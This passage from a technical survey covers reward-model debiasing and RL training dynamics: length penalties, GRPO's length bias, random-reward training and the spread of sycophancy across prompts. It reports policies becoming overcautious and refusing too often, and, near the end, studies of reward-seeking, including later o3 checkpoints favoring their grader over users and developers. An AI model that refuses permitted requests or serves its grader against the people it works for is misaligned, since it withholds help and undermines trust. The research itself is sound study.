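| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the larger penalty, answers became shorter, as intended, and MMLU accuracy did not change. But the policies became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, and their confidence predicted less reliably which answers were right. All four changes were statistically significant. Since training without a penalty had almost no effect on these measures, the penalty caused the damage. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy abandoned an answer when challenged, did not change significantly.

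The researchers interpret this as harmful substitution. Models tend to write more when they are unsure, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a policy trained to be brief can earn more reward by dropping its hedges. The evidence for this mechanism is indirect, because the researchers didn't check whether the reward model gave these policies' answers higher scores for sounding confident, or whether the policies refused more questions.

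The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those points and higher confidence for only 4. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, because the 95% interval for final accuracy is 29% to 52%.

More fundamentally, a fixed penalty may not represent debiasing. It has the same mathematical form as the projection, but the researchers chose its size by hand instead of estimating it from the reward model's reliance on length. There was also little length bias to remove. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the researchers capped them at 256. In a separate test, this reward model's scores had a correlation of just 0.13 with length among answers to the same prompt.

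A penalty of 8 made answers shorter than before training, so it overcorrected for a preference for length. With a penalty of 4, length stayed close to its starting level, and TriviaQA accuracy was 52%, with an interval of 47% to 57%. Lamparth and colleagues suspect that four seeds were too few to detect a real effect at that setting. The experiment therefore shows that penalizing one feature heavily can damage others that a developer isn't monitoring, but not that a well-estimated correction would do the same.

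According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three models with a fixed length penalty and found that quality still declined late in training. The policies had become overcautious and refused too often. Miao and colleagues gave examples of this but did not measure how often it happened with and without the penalty.

### Tests of published corrections

Learned corrections have their own weakness, which Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated by re-testing a method that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. The method fits a smooth curve of score against length across a whole set of prompts, then subtracts the curve. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models. They generated 64 answers to each prompt with a small Llama model and had each reward model pick the best one before and after the correction.

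On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled answers to all prompts. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, so the table gives the correlation within prompts, both on AlpacaEval and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the answers chosen with the corrected reward model on AlpacaEval, after adjusting for length.

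| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 | 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 | 51.2% |

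The method worked as intended for the older reward model. For the four newer ones, it left a preference for shorter answers on AlpacaEval and for longer answers on GSM8K. These preferences were usually stronger than the original bias.

Differences between prompts can produce this result. Suppose essay prompts get 600-word answers with an average score of 2, arithmetic prompts get 100-word answers with an average score of 1, and length makes no difference within either kind of prompt. In the pooled data, scores rise by about 0.2 points per 100 words. After the correction, every extra 100 words lowers an answer's score by 0.2 points, which at β = 0.1 divides its odds by 7.4, so the correction has introduced a bias against length. In mathematics, hard problems may get longer answers and lower scores, which would make the correction favor length instead. *ODIN* has a similar weakness because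 it measures the correlation with length during training over batches that mix prompts.

The effects on quality were small. Two of the five win rates were significantly below 50%, by less than 2 points, and two were significantly above it. The clearest loss was on GSM8K, where accuracy with the RM-RB2 model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The researchers used one default setting for the correction and measured no features other than length, so they can't tell whether substitution or overcorrection caused these losses.

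They also tested a linear probe, which finds and removes a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long from short answers to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, this moved all five within-prompt correlations toward zero. Win rates were between 51.5% and 54.4% for four reward models and 46.2% for RM-RB2. Three of the five researchers had helped develop the probe, so an independent comparison would be useful.

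A policy can exploit any dependence on length that remains in the reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a length correction for a critic model whose scores served as the reward in mathematics training. After the correction, score and length had a correlation of −0.26 among correct answers and +0.22 among incorrect ones, which could cancel out when the two groups are pooled. During training, answers became shorter or longer depending on the strength of the correction, and no strength produced a large, lasting gain in accuracy.

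### Measuring the policy's own answers

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that an auditor can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and the untargeted spurious features on answers from both optimized policies. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. The result is useful in practice because it shows which measurements are enough.

Published work rarely includes them. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 methods for reducing bias in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to show that it worked without side effects. Five showed a loss of quality on some test, though for two of these the only evidence was the survey's own re-test. Studies of another twelve reported better policies but tracked too few other features to rule out side effects. Studies of the remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. None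 of the studies measured the policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment.

This finding mostly reflects missing evidence, and many of the methods may work well. When researchers measured something other than the removed bias, the side effects were sometimes minor. For example, best-of-N sampling with Srivastava and colleagues' reward model led to refusals of harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than with an ordinary reward model.

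Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a new correction with best-of-N or a short training run from at least two reference policies of different origins. Developers should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reward model.

Such an audit covers only the features and abilities that someone chooses to measure. In the GRPO experiment, a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. The classification also uses averages, so it misses a change that makes some answers overconfident and others too timid. Measuring more features catches more side effects but also produces more false alarms. With ten independent features, each tested at the 5% level, a harmless correction would appear to have a side effect about 40% of the time.

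The result also holds only for the optimization pressure the auditor tests. A short run can reveal a side effect, but it can't rule out one that appears only under the stronger optimization of the full run, like the late rise in sycophancy in the earlier best-of-N example.

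## Changes that the training algorithm makes on its own

The closed form describes a policy that has reached the exact optimum on every prompt. Real training makes a few hundred or a few thousand small updates to one set of parameters, each based on a few sampled answers, and then stops. During these updates, features that don't affect the reward can become more or less common.

### What a single update changes

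GRPO, the algorithm in many of the experiments described so far, samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives answer i an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

R_i is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group's rewards. An update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

To track features through such updates, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use an equation from evolutionary biology that George Price published in 1970. If ω is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, then a feature g changes by

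$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[g]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{old}}(\omega,\,g)$$

For the KL-optimal policy, ω is exp(r/β)/Z(x), which gives the covariance identity. Price's version of the identity holds for any update, whatever its cause, so a feature becomes more common whenever an update favors answers that have it, even if this happens by chance.

Because groups are small, chance can push a policy toward one kind of answer. Suppose a policy gives two kinds of answer equally often, and a coin toss decides each reward. In a group with four answers of each kind, the two kinds earn different totals 73% of the time, and the update then favors the kind with the higher total. These changes accumulate within a training run, although they average out across many runs. They are also hard to reverse once one kind becomes rare, because the policy seldom samples it. This may be why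 most of the policies that GX-Chen and colleagues trained on two equally rewarded numbers ended up giving only one.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Zhong trained the same small Qwen model 60 times, with the same prompts in the same order, and every run ended with a somewhat different persona. Some of the trained models claimed to have feelings, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. But the model chose its own rewards in these runs, so chance differences early in a run could also change what was rewarded later.

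### Training on random rewards

Training on a random reward is the clearest test of what the algorithm does by itself. Every answer has the same expected reward, so the reward satisfies every invariance and every form of group parity, and the KL-optimal policy is the reference policy.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. After 300 steps, accuracy on MATH-500, a standard problem set, had risen by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Changing the probability of a reward to 0.1%, 30% or 70% gave similar gains at different speeds. When the probability was zero, the model did not change because all advantages were zero.

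During training, the share of answers that used code reasoning, in which the model writes out its solution as a Python program without running it, rose from 65% to over 90%. Before training, answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%, so a shift toward code would raise accuracy. But the shift can't explain the whole gain in accuracy, because even a rise to 100% code would have added only 11.5 points if accuracy within each kind of answer had stayed the same.

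The first version of the paper left the mechanism to later work. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a part of the GRPO loss that limits how much each update can change the policy. Developers often split a batch of answers across several updates, so the policy has already changed before the later ones. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than a set fraction, say 20%, clipping cancels any further push in the same direction.

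If a token starts at 90%, its clipping limits are 72% and 108%. Its probability can fall below the lower limit, where clipping leaves only the updates that raise it, but it can never exceed the upper limit. With random rewards, the other updates cancel on average, so the net effect is to raise the probability. A token that starts at 5% has limits of 4% and 6% and can cross either. Clipping can therefore make common tokens more common at the expense of rare ones, even though the reward contains no information.

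Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes two alternatives. One is contamination, in which the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The other alternative is the strength of the starting model. One study found the clipping bias too small to matter and saw gains in other model families. The review describes the question as open.

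Contamination could explain why a change of style raised the test score so much, but not what caused the style to change. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly alters the policy's entropy. A change in entropy would be enough to shift a feature such as code reasoning.

The effect depends heavily on the starting model. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards left Llama and OLMo models about the same or made them worse. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two starting models on identical answers with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. When the "question" was a string of random tokens, final accuracy also depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before it. The pattern also appeared in a Llama model, so it isn't unique to Qwen.

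A developer can measure the changes that the algorithm makes on its own by repeating a training run with random rewards. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's control run, accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, so the algorithm alone explains little of their result.

### Why the GRPO loss favors long wrong answers

The second test uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so length has no direct effect on it. Before any clipping, a GRPO update moves the policy's parameters in the direction

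$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla\log\pi(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})$$

Here G is the number of answers in the group, and |y_i| is the length of answer i in tokens. The inner sum is the direction that makes the whole answer more likely. GRPO multiplies this sum by the advantage divided by the answer's length, when it should multiply it by the advantage alone.

Suppose half the answers in a group are correct, so every advantage is +1 or −1. The last column shows the weights if the loss divides by a constant 1,000 tokens instead.

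| Answer | Length in tokens | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, constant divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | +0.005 | +0.001 |
| Correct | 800 | +0.00125 | +0.001 |
| Wrong | 200 | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| Wrong | 800 | −0.00125 | −0.001 |

GRPO pushes the short wrong answer down four times as hard as the long one, so wrong answers tend to get longer. It also pushes the short correct answer up four times as hard as the long one, so correct answers tend to get shorter. Exact optimization would not change the relative odds of the two wrong answers, because they have the same reward.

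Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* while studying DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose answers grew longer throughout training. Many people had interpreted this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason more deeply. The paper's corrected loss, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of each answer's length and doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

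The comparison of the two losses used Qwen2.5-1.5B, competition mathematics problems and no KL penalty. Answers got longer under both losses as the reward rose, so some lengthening did accompany real learning. Under GRPO, they kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off, while the corrected loss limited their length. The corrected loss also made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, without reducing accuracy. It removed both divisions at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

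*RL in Name Only?* (2025) derives the same bias and traces much of it to wrong answers. Training on both correct and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers from an average of 281 tokens to 295 and left correct ones at 212. The change is small and was measured on only 100 problems.

The size of the bias varies between setups. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO when the updates from correct and wrong answers roughly balance, and matters more in a related algorithm that clips whole answers. The paper also predicts that answers will get shorter when accuracy is high and longer when it is low. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers were much longer than correct ones when training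 started from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose answers to the same prompt vary widely in length. Training was more stable for a model whose answers varied less in length.

Liu and colleagues also found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked divided the loss by answer length, although the PPO formula doesn't. Some of the increase in answer length that researchers have blamed on reward models may therefore come from the training code, in which case correcting the reward model would not remove it.

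### Small score differences after rescaling

A separate problem, which Liu and colleagues point out, is that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy or very hard prompts. If one answer in 64 is correct, the standard deviation is 0.12, compared with 0.5 when half are correct, so the division enlarges the advantages about four times as much. Features of the answers to such prompts will influence the policy more.

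When a reward model gives continuous scores, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can also magnify tiny violations of invariance. Suppose eight answers are equally good, and the reward model scores the four with lists at 0.51 and the four in prose at 0.50. At β = 0.1, the KL-optimal policy would raise the odds of a list by only about 10%. But the standard deviation within the group is 0.005, so GRPO gives the lists an advantage of +1 and the prose −1, the same as on a prompt where half the answers are right and half are wrong. An auditor who tolerates a difference of 0.01 because typical differences in quality are much larger may be relying on a scale that GRPO discards.

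### Reward variance and early stopping

An algorithm that keeps the original scale has the opposite weakness, because it learns slowly when scores are close together. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* analyses this using the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores among the policy's own answers to a prompt. If each answer has its own adjustable parameter θ_y, the average reward changes with that parameter at the rate

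$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big)$$

When all the likely answers score close to the average, the second factor (distance from the average) is small for them, and the first (probability) is small for every other answer, so the policy barely moves. The paper proves, for language models in general, that the time needed for a fixed gain in reward is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

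Ranking accuracy doesn't depend on the size of score differences, so even a perfectly accurate reward model can produce scores with variance close to zero. The paper proves that training with such a model can improve true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives a very high score to one good answer. With exact optimization, a developer could compensate for compressed scores by lowering β. In practice, developers usually stop after a few passes through the prompts, partly to avoid overoptimization, so the speed of improvement affects the final policy.

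To test this, the researchers trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained proxy reward models on different mixtures of the starting policy's answers and answers from a public dataset. They also built a perfectly accurate proxy by compressing the true reward without changing its rankings, and put all the rewards on a common scale.

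| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on starting policy's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, starting policy's answers only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy, half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy, dataset answers only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one proxy raised true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. But with longer training, the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the starting policy's answers. These figures come from only a few reward models, one deliberately built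 to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

The best reward model also depends on the starting policy. Suppose one answer scores 1 and all others score 0. The variance of the reward is 0.25 if the policy gives that answer half the time and 0.001 if it does so once in a thousand times. A reward model that favors a different answer could train the first policy slowly and the second quickly. In experiments with four public reward models and several Pythia and Llama policies, the reward model that led to the highest true reward differed between policies. The least accurate of the four on RewardBench had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but not in true reward.

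Some of the corrections described earlier, such as training a reward model to score paraphrases or different groups' answers equally, also narrow the spread of scores. A corrected reward model could pass its audit and still produce a weaker policy simply because the policy learns more slowly. If scores are closer together on one group's prompts, the policy may also improve less for that group before training stops.

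Early stopping also holds back rare features. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) approximates the growth of a behavior under GRPO as

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx c\,g\,p(1-p)$$

where L is the log-odds of the behavior, p its current frequency, g its reward advantage in standard deviations, and c a constant of the training setup. At p = 1%, the log-odds rise about 25 times more slowly than at 50%. The closed form has no such delay and multiplies the odds by the same factor from any starting point. A short run may therefore leave a rare fault almost unchanged even if the closed form predicts that it will become common. According to the report, combining a behavior's starting frequency with its reward advantage predicted its later frequency better than the starting frequency did.

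### Habits that spread from one prompt to another

The closed form treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts. Soubki and colleagues' main experiment shows how much this can matter. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the user suggests an answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. They then tested it on questions where the suggestion was always wrong.

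Exact optimization on questions with wrong suggestions would make the policy follow suggestions less often, because following them earns nothing. But when at least half of the suggestions during training had been right, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When 10% or 25% had been right, or there had been no suggestions, the test suggestions had almost no effect on the final answers. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess. Following suggestions had earned reward on some training prompts, and the models went on to follow them on prompts where it earned none.

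Summing Price's covariance over the updates matched the measured change in sycophancy to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the suggestion always decides the answer. Soubki and colleagues note that the covariance explains a change after each update but doesn't forecast it, because calculating ω requires the updated policy.

The effects of training are harder to forecast when traits affect one another. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) trained models to show one trait and measured changes in other traits. Much of the change did not depend on which trait the training targeted. The best forecast for one model was the pattern of changes in other models trained with the same method and data.

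Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favors strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and does that.

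A calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose each update that rewards a strategy multiplies its odds by 1.01. Over 1,000 updates in a single environment, a trick specific to that environment and a general strategy both gain a factor of about 21,000, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. If the updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each specific trick gains a factor of only about 2.7, while the general strategy still gains about 21,000. The general strategy can then overtake the tricks even if it started 1,000 times rarer. *Physics of RL*, which studies a similar toy model, also finds that enough variety can make up for a very low starting frequency.

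The researchers verified the framework in several reinforcement learning setups, but evidence about reward-seeking itself is mixed. An earlier study by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in training favored their grader's preferences more when these conflicted with what users or developers wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.
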